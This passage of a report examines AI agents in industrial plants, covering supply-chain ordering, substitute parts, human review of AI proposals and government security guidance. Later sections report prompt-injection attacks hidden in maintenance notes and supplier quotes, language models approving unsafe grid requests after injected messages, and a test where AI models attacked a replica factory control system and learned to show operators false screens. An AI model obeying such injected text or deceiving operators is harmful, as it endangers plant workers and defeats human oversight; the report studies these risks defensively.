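Wrongly excluding suppliers can make shortages worse. DLA lost about 3,000 vendors, or 22 percent, between 2016 and 2022, which led to delays and higher prices, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. Poor communication about delivery times, prices and quality contributed to that loss. An overcautious scoring system could have the same effect by leaving a plant with one supplier for a part that used to have three.

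### Language-model agents that manage stock

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the Beer Game, a classic exercise for business students. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks.

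A language model played each role in a 25-week game, with 30 runs per model. In every run, customer demand was 4 units a week at first, then 8.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

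Without extra training, Qwen's average cost was 77 percent below that of student teams, and GPT-5 mini's was 33 percent below. These percentages do not quite fit the table, since one implies an average student cost of about 6,900 and the other about 5,900. By either figure, the cost of GPT-5 mini's worst run was higher than the average student team's. It would be fairer to compare that run with the students' worst games, but a company that tested the agent only once could easily have got a misleading result.

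Small differences between runs grew as orders moved up the chain. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". They measure it by comparing how much two neighbouring companies' orders vary across runs in the same week. If the standard deviation is 1 unit for the retailer's orders and 3 units for the wholesaler's, the variance has grown ninefold. The variation persisted even when customers bought 4 units every week, so it came from the agents' decisions.

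Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make the orders steadier, because the agents shared systematic mistakes, such as failing to count goods already on the way, that recurred each time the question was repeated. A fixed budget worked better. It cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick by stopping the agents from placing huge orders after a shortage. Extra training helped Qwen most, but the successful version used cost data from all four companies, which competing firms may not want to share.

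*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of language models also amplified orders up the supply chain, although their orders varied much less than people's. Sharing information reduced this amplification for most groups.

Neither experiment shows how well agents buy spare parts. A plant may need a given part only once every few years, and buying it involves part numbers, substitutes and approvals. Long and colleagues also tested models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, and stronger models may be steadier.

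The same kind of overreaction could happen when many plants buy from one supplier. Suppose 20 plants each order one bed of resin a month, and a fire cuts the supplier's output by 10 percent, to 18 beds. If every plant's agent reads the news and orders three beds, the supplier receives orders for 60 beds and can fill only 18. The agents then see longer delivery times and order even earlier. Agents built on the same model may be especially likely to react alike.

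A plant can limit how much it adds to a shortage by comparing each order with expected use, stock, and goods already on the way. Orders above a set amount should go to a person, who can approve emergency purchases that a rigid budget would block. Before a company lets agents at several sites buy parts, it should also simulate them all reacting to the same shortage.

### Substitutes, counterfeits and safety approvals

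When a part will be late, an agent may look for a substitute with the same dimensions and pressure rating. Those properties are easy to search for, but they may not be the ones that make the part safe. At Texas City, the two pipe elbows were the same size but made of different steels, and the one made of the wrong steel failed months later.

A replacement part can work well and still invalidate a safety approval. Suppose engineers calculated the reliability of a plant's safety instrumented system using the failure rate of its pressure sensor model. A sensor from another maker may fit the same connection and give the same readings but have a different failure rate. Until somebody repeats the assessment, the plant has no basis for claiming the original level of protection. A motor in an area with flammable gas may also need a certificate for that use, which a replacement of the same size and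 power may not have.

In US defence purchasing, *Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023) similarly defines item risk by a product's intended use and includes safety problems. A gasket that is fine on a water pipe may be dangerous on an acid line, so an agent needs an approved-parts list for each position in the plant, not just for each type of part.

The Pentagon's supplier risk report does not account for whether a company is on DLA's list of qualified manufacturers, so a supplier with a good score and an excellent delivery record may not be approved to make the part.

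The engineer responsible for the equipment should review any part that is not identical to the approved one, and the purchasing software should block the order until that review is complete. The agent must include the review time in its delivery estimate. A substitute that needs a 21-day review and arrives 5 days after it is ordered takes 26 days, longer than an original part that arrives in 20 days.

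Counterfeits need a separate check because a fake can have the right part number and convincing paperwork. Attackers can also forge documents to fool an agent. The plant should buy from the manufacturer or an authorized dealer where possible, confirm serial numbers with the manufacturer, and inspect critical parts on arrival. DLA also marks some microcircuits with DNA so that it can identify them later. For an alloy pipe elbow, a quick test of the metal before installation would catch the wrong steel, whether the part is counterfeit or was supplied by mistake.

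## Whether engineers catch wrong recommendations

Engineers who review an agent's proposals are supposed to reject the wrong ones, whether they concern a repair, a setpoint or a spare part. Intel's approval queue and many research designs depend on this. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), for example, describes an agent that adjusts a simulated plant. Human engineers make the final decisions because language models fail unpredictably. That unpredictability is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it also makes reviewing hard, because nobody can say in advance which proposals need the closest look.

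Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen, or to overlook a fault because the software did not mention it. Control-room experiments have mostly measured how people perform when the advice is good, so they provide little evidence of how often either error happens.

### Operators with and without AI advice

The closest experiments come from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, an EU-funded research project. The researchers simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with 80 alarms, some irrelevant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 volunteers who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had AI recommendations. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and none of the results come from experienced control-room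 staff.

Each participant dealt with three faults. When the pressure control on a methanol tank failed, they had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. When the main nitrogen supply failed, they had to switch to a slow backup. The last fault was a broken temperature control that nobody could repair from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague worked on the equipment.

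The AI was not a language model. It used an influence diagram, a map of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | evidence)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is a possible state of the plant, and *U* is the value of taking that action in that state, based on costs such as a destroyed tank. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning, then suggested an exact setting. For the first fault, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second component suggested 5.6. If the exact setting fell outside the diagram's range, participants saw only the range.

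The table gives average times in seconds.

| Fault | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Full response, without AI | Full response, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group clearly acted sooner on the first two faults. This may be partly because the software could flag a fault before the alarm sounded. In the pressure scenario, the group's lead shrank from 169 seconds at the first action to 80 seconds at the full response, and the 80-second difference could be due to chance. Both differences in the temperature scenario, which was the hardest, could also be due to chance.

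*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment and found that people with AI advice set the controls closer to the values in the operating procedure, but the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were about the same in both groups. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

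Mietkiewicz and colleagues say the AI reduced workload, but overall workload on the standard questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration differed significantly, and even that result is fairly weak because it was one of seven measures.

The AI group also seemed to understand the situation less well. Researchers asked three spoken questions during each scenario, without pausing it, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored lower overall, which is worrying because people who don't know what the plant is doing are less able to notice wrong advice. However, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists separate wording for AI users on the first two questions, which asked them about the AI's suggestion as well as the alarms. The third question, about what would change after the participant's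 action, had the same wording for everyone, and the AI group apparently scored lower on that too, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. Participants' ratings of their own awareness showed no significant difference between the groups, which could mean that the AI group did not notice what they were missing.

An older experiment, by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), also found that good advice helps. Abbas and colleagues report that a support system for choosing procedures in a nuclear plant cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent among 32 graduate students. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the experiment did not measure situation awareness.

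### When the advice did not work

None of the formaldehyde scenarios included deliberately wrong advice to test whether participants would reject it. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as optimal and counted any departure from them as error, so a participant who correctly overrode a bad value would have scored badly.

They defend this choice by noting that people who departed further from the suggestions took longer to recover the plant. This is evidence that the advice was good in these scenarios, but confusion could also have caused participants both to set the wrong values and to recover slowly.

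Two of the scenarios included advice that was temporarily wrong. When the nitrogen supply failed, the software first diagnosed a control valve fault, then gave the correct diagnosis after about ten seconds. People with the AI took 63 seconds on average to act, so many of them had probably not yet acted before the correction.

In the temperature scenario, the software recommended switching to manual control and changing the flow of cooling water. This had no effect, and the software then instructed the participant to call the supervisor. The scenario is closer to a test of whether reviewers catch wrong advice, but participants had to try the advice to discover that it didn't work, and the software suggested what to do next. An engineer who approves the wrong repair may see no sign of the mistake for weeks.

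*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) covers all 92 people in the wider experiment, which also included groups with paper procedures. Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time.

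Some participants stopped using the AI when it seemed to contradict the written procedure. The AI's instructions were a shortened version of that procedure, and following both at once caused confusion and hurt performance. These participants did not reject the advice because they had found an error in it, so a plant that counts rejections as proof of careful review would be wrong to count theirs. Amazu and colleagues mostly don't report how many people did each of these things, so their observations are more useful for designing a better test than for estimating how common the problems are.

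### Alarm overload

A single fault can set off many alarms. A failed pump, for example, changes flows, levels and temperatures elsewhere in the plant. The operator then has to find the alarm that matters while others keep sounding.

The guideline EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2 recommend an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, or roughly 150 a day. Under this guidance, about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage for long, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

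During the temperature scenario, the supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, but according to Amazu and colleagues, none of them did. An AI agent that names the most important alarm is giving much the same instruction, and people may find it just as hard to follow while other alarms are flashing. Colour-coding the alarms by priority seemed to help. The group without it chose alarms by trial and error, opened more screens than necessary and responded more slowly.

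Adding an agent can make the overload worse. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2026), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, warn that the amount of information can overwhelm operators, particularly during abnormal events, and that designers add to the problem when they build digital twins without considering how operators will use them.

Recommended alarm rates are a poor guide to how many proposals an engineer can review. Thirty proposals in an eight-hour shift is one every 16 minutes, which would be acceptable for alarms. But an alarm should have a known response, while an engineer reviewing a proposal has to judge a diagnosis, a part and a date. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, thirty checks take seven and a half hours.

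### Tests of language-model assistants

*Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant installed on the system that cleans tanks and pipes at a working beverage factory. Fixed rules label the cleaning process as normal, warning or critical and raise the safety alarms. The language model answers operators' questions about the data and has no control over the equipment, so an invented answer cannot suppress an alarm.

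The researchers monitored 24 cleaning runs over six months and analysed three, chosen to represent normal operation, mild problems and serious problems. In spot checks, the median error in the figures the model reported was below 3 percent. This is reassuring about the figures but is little evidence that the diagnoses were right, because the model could report a pump's flow correctly and still be wrong that the pump is wearing out. The researchers list comparing the warnings with maintenance records as future work.

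The rule-based labels matched the process limits about 98 percent of the time in the alkaline wash, even when conditions were poor. Since the labels come from rules about those same limits, this mainly shows that the software applied its rules correctly. In the final rinse of the worst run, the label changed about ten times a minute. If every change had triggered an alarm, the operator would have received about 100 in ten minutes, far above the threshold for an alarm flood. González-Potes and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels to prevent this.

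They did not measure whether operators worked faster, made better decisions or spotted mistakes when using the assistant. They call for a controlled comparison with the ordinary control screens. This seems the right next step, and the comparison should preferably include some wrong answers from the assistant.

Other tests are smaller or further from plant work. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US rated a language model's answers to six questions about manufacturing equipment. Ratings like these show whether people find an answer useful, but a convincing wrong answer can also get a high rating.

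*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) gives better evidence about attention, though its participants were guiding a simulated rescue, not running a plant. Eye tracking showed that people with language-model guidance looked more at the chat window and less at the scene. Experts kept checking the scene, while novices relied more on the AI. If plant engineers behave similarly, the junior staff who gain most from an agent's help may also be the least likely to catch its errors. This is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because eye tracking records where people look, not whether they accept a wrong answer.

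Language-model support can also reduce mistakes. *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM‑Supported Industrial Workflows* reports that people in a simulated assembly task were under less strain and worked more reliably when they changed a robot's path by typing requests. In that task, the robot's next movement shows whether the request worked, whereas a reviewer of maintenance proposals rarely gets feedback so quickly.

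Short experiments may also miss how habits develop. Participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment spent less than an hour on the three scenarios, which is too short to show whether months of good advice could make them complacent. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes this research in its review and recommends how to design experiments with repeated algorithm use.

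### How a better agent can weaken review

Suppose an agent makes 30 proposals a shift, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the wrong ones. Then three proposals are wrong and the reviewers approve 0.9 of them in an average shift. In general,

wrong approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* is the agent's error rate, and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

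Suppose the agent then improves until only 1 percent of its proposals are wrong. Reviewers see an error about once every three shifts, get used to clicking "accept", and catch only 30 percent of errors. Wrong approvals fall to 0.21 a shift, which is only about a fourfold reduction even though the agent's error rate fell tenfold.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong proposals per shift | Wrong approvals per shift |
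|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These catch rates are invented, but the table shows when a better agent can lead to more wrong approvals. If the agent makes half as many errors but the reviewers' catch rate falls to 30 percent, wrong approvals rise slightly, from 0.9 to 1.05. If the agent becomes ten times better, wrong approvals fall even if reviewers catch nothing. A plant should therefore welcome a much better agent, but it shouldn't assume that a modest upgrade makes approvals safer.

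As an agent improves, the share of its wrong recommendations that engineers catch can fall, even if they stay alert. The agent probably stops making obvious mistakes first, such as proposing a part for the wrong machine. The remaining errors are more likely to be plausible diagnoses, like the ones that explained all six readings in the simulated chemical plant.

Review is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 30 percent of those, they prevent 0.09 wrong approvals a shift, or one for about every 330 proposals they read. That may still be worthwhile if the error would have sent somebody to open a pressurized line, but for routine filter orders the reviewers' time would be better used elsewhere.

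### Designs that might make review work

*Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) names overreliance as a risk in drug manufacturing and recommends several layers of control. The experiments described above did not test the common remedies against deliberately wrong advice, so each is supported only by indirect evidence and reasoning about how it would work.

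The formaldehyde plant study provides some support for colour-coding by priority and for clear screen design in general. One participant hit the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An approval screen should not put "accept" and "reject" side by side in the same colour.

Showing the raw data and sources takes little work and gives a careful reviewer something to check. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who thought it important to validate the AI's advice opened more of the plant's detailed screens. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the data mostly help people who already want to look. The rescue experiment is a reason to put the readings beside the recommendation, so the engineer can see them without leaving the chat. The agent should also not be the only one choosing which readings to show. If it attributes a problem to a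 bearing, the screen should include measurements that could disprove that diagnosis, such as vibration at the pump's foundation.

Asking for the engineer's own diagnosis first should reduce the influence of the agent's answer. On the cooling-water pump, the engineer would see the rise in vibration and write down "loose bolt" or "worn bearing" before seeing the software's conclusion. Mietkiewicz and colleagues offer some indirect support. They think people who work through the ordinary procedures understand the situation better, and they recommend relying on the AI mainly when time is too short for that. But at five minutes each, thirty diagnoses take two and a half hours, so a plant would probably reserve this for expensive or dangerous jobs. It also suits maintenance better than emergencies, when, according to *OperAItor*, operators must interpret the alarms, find the likely cause, compare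 responses and act before the protection system shuts the plant down.

Planting known errors is the only one of these remedies that also measures how often reviewers miss wrong recommendations. The software occasionally inserts a proposal that engineers have made wrong on purpose, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. The software must block a planted proposal from taking effect if the reviewer accepts it, and tell the reviewer afterwards that it was planted.

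A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 21 of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. The planted errors also need to resemble the agent's real ones, since a proposal that refers to a nonexistent pump is easier to spot than a plausible wrong diagnosis. The plant also has to count the good proposals that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

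Approval logs could add to this evidence without interrupting anyone. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether records of operators' actions in the formaldehyde simulator can predict, without eye trackers, who will respond correctly to an alarm. A plant could look for reviewers who accept complex repairs within seconds, although quick approval of a familiar job may be sound.

Limiting the number of proposals helps even if vigilance stays the same. In the original example, cutting proposals from 30 to 15 would reduce wrong approvals from 0.9 to 0.45 and give reviewers twice as long for each proposal. But the agent would hold back 13 or 14 good proposals, some of which may concern real faults. Merging duplicates and batching routine jobs is safer than hiding whatever falls below a cut-off.

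Requiring a second reviewer can be the strongest protection if the two people work independently. If each catches 70 percent of errors, both miss only 9 percent, and wrong approvals fall from 0.9 to 0.27 per shift. Independence is hard to achieve when both read the same persuasive explanation and the second can see the first one's signature. If the second reviewer catches only 20 percent of the errors the first missed, wrong approvals fall only to 0.72 per shift, a small gain for twice the work. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the first reviewer's verdict, and preferably come from a different team.

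Planted errors are probably the best place to start, since the results would show a plant whether any of the other measures are working.

### What a human reviewer can add

Reviewers are useful even if they miss many errors, because they know things that are not in any database. Operators at the Korean air-handling plant ignore a dew-point sensor that reads high, but an agent that has not been told this may base a diagnosis on its readings. An engineer may also know that a contractor removed a pipe support yesterday, or that a particular pump always shakes for a day after cleaning.

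A named reviewer also gives the plant someone who can reject a proposal and must justify approving it. Regulators value this accountability. PharmTech (2026) reports that draft European rules for drug manufacturing would keep language models out of critical uses and make qualified staff responsible for confirming their output in other uses. But this responsibility only helps if the reviewer has enough time and information to exercise it. Managers who send one engineer thirty proposals and allow two minutes for each have largely made the decisions themselves, even if the engineer signs them.

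Engineers can also have the equipment inspected before they act on a recommendation. In the temperature scenario, the software's first advice failed and the control room could not solve the problem, so the supervisor sent a field operator to the equipment. An engineer who doubts that a pump's bearing is worn can check the foundation bolts with a spanner in a few minutes, which an agent reading a copy of the plant's data cannot do. To make inspection easy, the approval screen should offer "inspect first" as well as "accept" and "reject", and the software should not count inspection time against the engineer.

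## Government guidance on AI in operational technology

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad proposal if somebody has tampered with the agent or its data. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published on December 3, 2025, gives advice on preventing this and on using AI safely in plants more generally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA wrote it with two other US agencies and one each from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks, but most of it makes sense for any factory.

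The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary and that it does not override existing legal obligations. A plant can still make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

### The four principles

| Principle | What it asks of a plant owner |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI fails, agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its output |
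| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether an existing method would do, protect plant data, and question suppliers about built-in AI |
| Establish governance and assurance | Make named roles accountable, include AI in security audits, and test it away from the live plant first |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Keep people involved in critical decisions, log what the AI does, and plan for its failure |

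To illustrate the second principle, CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets before choosing a system: 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. Setting targets first is good practice, but the example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. The company sets no target for missed failures, which would usually be worse.

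### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners give their strongest warning under reliability in the guidance's table of risks. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because AI can invent plausible but false information.

The guidance does not define a safety decision. On a narrow reading, its warning covers only decisions such as when to shut down a reactor, which plants already give to a separate safety instrumented system. On a wider reading, it also covers deciding whether a pipe is empty enough to open. The wider reading is more sensible, since the workers at the Deer Park refinery died after opening the wrong pipe joint. Under that reading, an agent could still find the drawing and the isolation procedure, but a person at the pipe would decide whether it is safe to open.

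For other decisions, the agencies are less strict. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Google's cooling software acts without human approval, which is more autonomy than the agencies advise, but it has the kind of fallback they recommend.

### Applying the guidance to one agent

The agent that monitors the cooling-water pump needs the pump's vibration, speed and pressure readings, its work orders, and stock records. It does not need the safety system's logic or a map of the control network. CISA and its partners single out such engineering records for protection because they stay useful to attackers for a long time. Live readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain them, so the plant should agree with the supplier on how the supplier may use and store them.

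Withholding information can make the agent less accurate, as Joo and Kim's tests showed. The plant could describe only the cooling system to the agent, or run the model on its own computers.

The agencies prefer outbound connections from the control network. A program inside that network sends readings to a database on the business side, and the agent queries the database. The agent has no standing connection into the control network, so an intruder who takes over the agent cannot use it as a route to the controllers. If the agent needs a reading that the plant does not export, such as motor current, an engineer has to add it to the export.

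This arrangement suits an agent that only gives advice. An agent that changes the pump's speed needs a path back into the control network, which removes much of the protection.

The guidance also calls for clear roles for everyone who develops, runs or uses the AI. At this plant, the reliability engineer might approve changes to the alert threshold, while the control-system team decides which readings to export. The supplier should not be able to install a new language model until the plant has tested it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

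For each proposal, the plant should log the time, the readings the agent used, its output, the model version, the tool calls and the name of the person who approved the proposal. The agencies want the AI to have its own identity in the log. If the agent creates work orders under an engineer's login, nobody can later tell whether the agent or the engineer created a given order. The agent should not have write access to the log, or an intruder could use the agent to erase evidence.

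When the agent is off, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. The pump's controller still holds the pressure without the agent, and the alarm at 7.1 millimetres per second still works, but somebody has to resume regular vibration checks and look up spare parts by hand. The agencies also recommend setting a level of performance below which the plant stops using the AI, but they don't suggest a figure. For example, the plant might switch the agent off after it misses two faults in three months.

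Running the whole plant by hand is much harder. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A plant in the other 85 percent should not rely on manual operation as the fallback for an agent that controls equipment.

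### When the copied data are false

A one-way copy stops the agent from sending commands to the controllers, but it does not check whether the readings are correct. If the pump's sensor reports 2.8 millimetres per second when the real figure is 4.6, the copy will also contain 2.8, and an engineer who checks the agent's work against the same database will miss the error.

An attacker could falsify a reading at the sensor, in the controller, or in the software that collects the data. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (October 2026) described a laboratory test in which AI models attacked a replica of a factory's control system. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models but often did not stop them, and one model worked out that it could make the operators' screens show false information.

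*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured how much false data can weaken a safety check. The experiment simulated a local power grid with 26 solar installations. Each request asked to let some installations export more power, which was unsafe if it pushed the voltage above a limit. A checker simulated the effect of every request before deciding whether to approve it.

| Checker | Unsafe requests approved when solar data were false |
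|---|---|
| Uses the same data as the agent, with standard tests for bad data | 95% |
| Also asks the solar installations for their readings again | 94% |
| Also reads up to four electricity meters on a separate channel and makes a small trial change | 3.1% |

Asking again barely helped because the attacker could repeat the same false values. The separate meters helped much more, but the best checker also rejected 22 percent of safe requests, compared with 3 percent for the ordinary one. All the safe requests were within 1 percent of the voltage limit, so the best checker would probably reject fewer in everyday use.

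The 3.1 percent figure is also too optimistic if an attacker knows how the checker works. An attack designed for the best checker got 87 percent of unsafe requests past it. After Xia closed that gap, a new attack still got 20 percent through. Mistakes in the grid's records can also let unsafe requests through. When they listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the supply, the ordinary checker approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the best one approved 12 percent.

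CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For the cooling-water pump, a second vibration sensor wired to the same controller would not be a fully independent check, because an intruder in that controller could falsify both readings. A technician's reading from a handheld meter would be independent. A plant can't make these checks for every reading, but it can make them before replacing an expensive part or dismissing a serious warning.

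Recent language models may look for independent evidence without being told to. Xia let three Claude models from late 2026 decide on requests with no checker in place. The models read the separate meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases, and none of the 174 unsafe requests they handled with falsified data led to a violation. But when the test included a message saying that verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Claude Opus 5.5 approved none. Enforcing the best checker outside the agents blocked all three of these approvals.

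### Instructions hidden in documents

That message is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the text it reads as the same kind of input. An old maintenance note could contain an instruction to treat vibration alerts on a particular pump as resolved, or a supplier's quote could contain an instruction to rank that supplier first.

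Separating the control network does not prevent this, because maintenance notes and supplier documents usually reach the agent through business systems.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested such attacks on six industrial tasks, including writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, extracting data from supplier quotes, and summarizing chemical safety sheets. Across 3,000 trials with five models, 65.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 57 percent when the instruction was inside the source document, as it would be in a tampered maintenance note, and 73 percent when it was added to the end of the prompt.

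Three small open models followed the hidden instructions in more than 80 percent of trials, GPT-4o did so in 56 percent, and a Claude Sonnet model did so in only 10.7 percent. But attacks that replaced a true fact with a false one succeeded against the Claude model 45 percent of the time. On work orders, such attacks succeeded in 97 percent of trials across all five models.

False facts are probably harder to resist than an instruction to ignore all previous rules because they look like ordinary corrections, while the instruction is much more obviously out of place. A genuine maintenance note might say that an earlier reading was wrong, and a useful agent should take that into account.

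These rates don't show how often an attack would succeed in a real plant. Watson and colleagues used invented documents, and four of the five models they tested are small or old. Their paper also gives two different version numbers for the Claude model. A program counted successful attacks by searching the output for text that would indicate one, so it may have counted some warnings as successes because they quoted the false value. In one case, however, the Claude model did fail, because it flagged a suspicious passage but repeated the confidential reference number in its warning.

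Other research suggests that better models have not removed the problem. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *NRT-Bench* that teams of language-model agents running a simulated nuclear plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 percent of attack sessions, depending on the model.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend filtering inputs for malicious instructions, but acknowledge that this only partly reduces the risk. A plant should therefore also limit what an agent can do if it follows a bad instruction. Their guidance describes a fictional purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took each action. If the agent could only draft orders, the attacker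 would still need a buyer to approve one.

The software should check important facts in the agent's output against a second source. If a note describes a technician replacing a bearing in March, the storeroom should have a record of issuing one.

### Drift, lost skills and suppliers

AI can also become less reliable without an attack. Model drift is a loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data. Suppose technicians fit a pump with a new impeller, the rotating part that moves the water, and its normal vibration falls from 2.8 to 2 millimetres per second. A detector trained before the change would treat a later rise to 2.8 as normal, although it is 40 percent above the new baseline.

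CISA and its partners recommend monitoring for drift, updating models with new data, and testing them in simulation before use. As with Intel's chilled-water models, an update could cause the detector to treat a worn machine as normal, so engineers should test each update on past faults as well as recent data. The plant description in the agent's prompt also goes out of date, so engineers should update and test it too.

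The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They recommend training and written procedures for working without the AI. Asking technicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the agent's would also help preserve these skills.

Dependence on suppliers can start without a decision to buy an agent, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection. The agencies advise owners to ask suppliers:

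- which AI features a product contains and where the models run
- whether the supplier will train its models on the plant's data
- whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection
- whether the plant can switch the AI features off
- whether the supplier will warn customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice

A warning about bad advice is especially useful because another customer may discover a fault first. The plant should also ask how long the supplier will support the current model. It should keep its own copy of the agent's logs and settings in case it has to change suppliers.

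### Official guidance from 2026

In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led joint guidance on connecting industrial systems securely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*, predictive maintenance is one of the uses these connections support. A plant may therefore open a new connection for an agent that predicts bearing failures, even if the agent can only read data.

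In April, CISA and other US agencies published advice on applying "zero trust" to industrial networks, which means continually checking every user and device on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that the agencies acknowledge this is difficult with old equipment that keeps few logs and that operators can rarely take offline for updates. Where modern protections will not work, the agencies suggest extra monitoring and strict access rules.

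*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is the most relevant of the later documents. It was written by six agencies from five countries. It mainly covers agents in office IT and refers readers to the December guidance for industrial systems. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and being able to return to an earlier version.

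A strict reading of the low-risk rule would exclude many of the jobs companies want industrial agents to do. Summarizing the pump's vibration history is probably low-risk, but drafting a work order to open a line that may contain toxic gas is not, even if an engineer has to approve it. A plant that ignores the rule for such jobs should at least write down why it considers the other protections sufficient.

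In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers, particularly those exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. In October, the US National Security Agency published zero-trust advice for industrial systems used in defence. The agency warned that adding AI to these systems creates new ways to attack them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

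### The cost for smaller plants

A plant that followed all of the December guidance would need test equipment, regular security assessments, detailed logs, negotiated contracts, and experts in industrial control, IT and AI. BP, the only plant operator that CISA and its partners name as a contributor, can afford these, but a town waterworks with six employees probably can't. The agencies provide neither cost estimates nor a shorter list for small plants.

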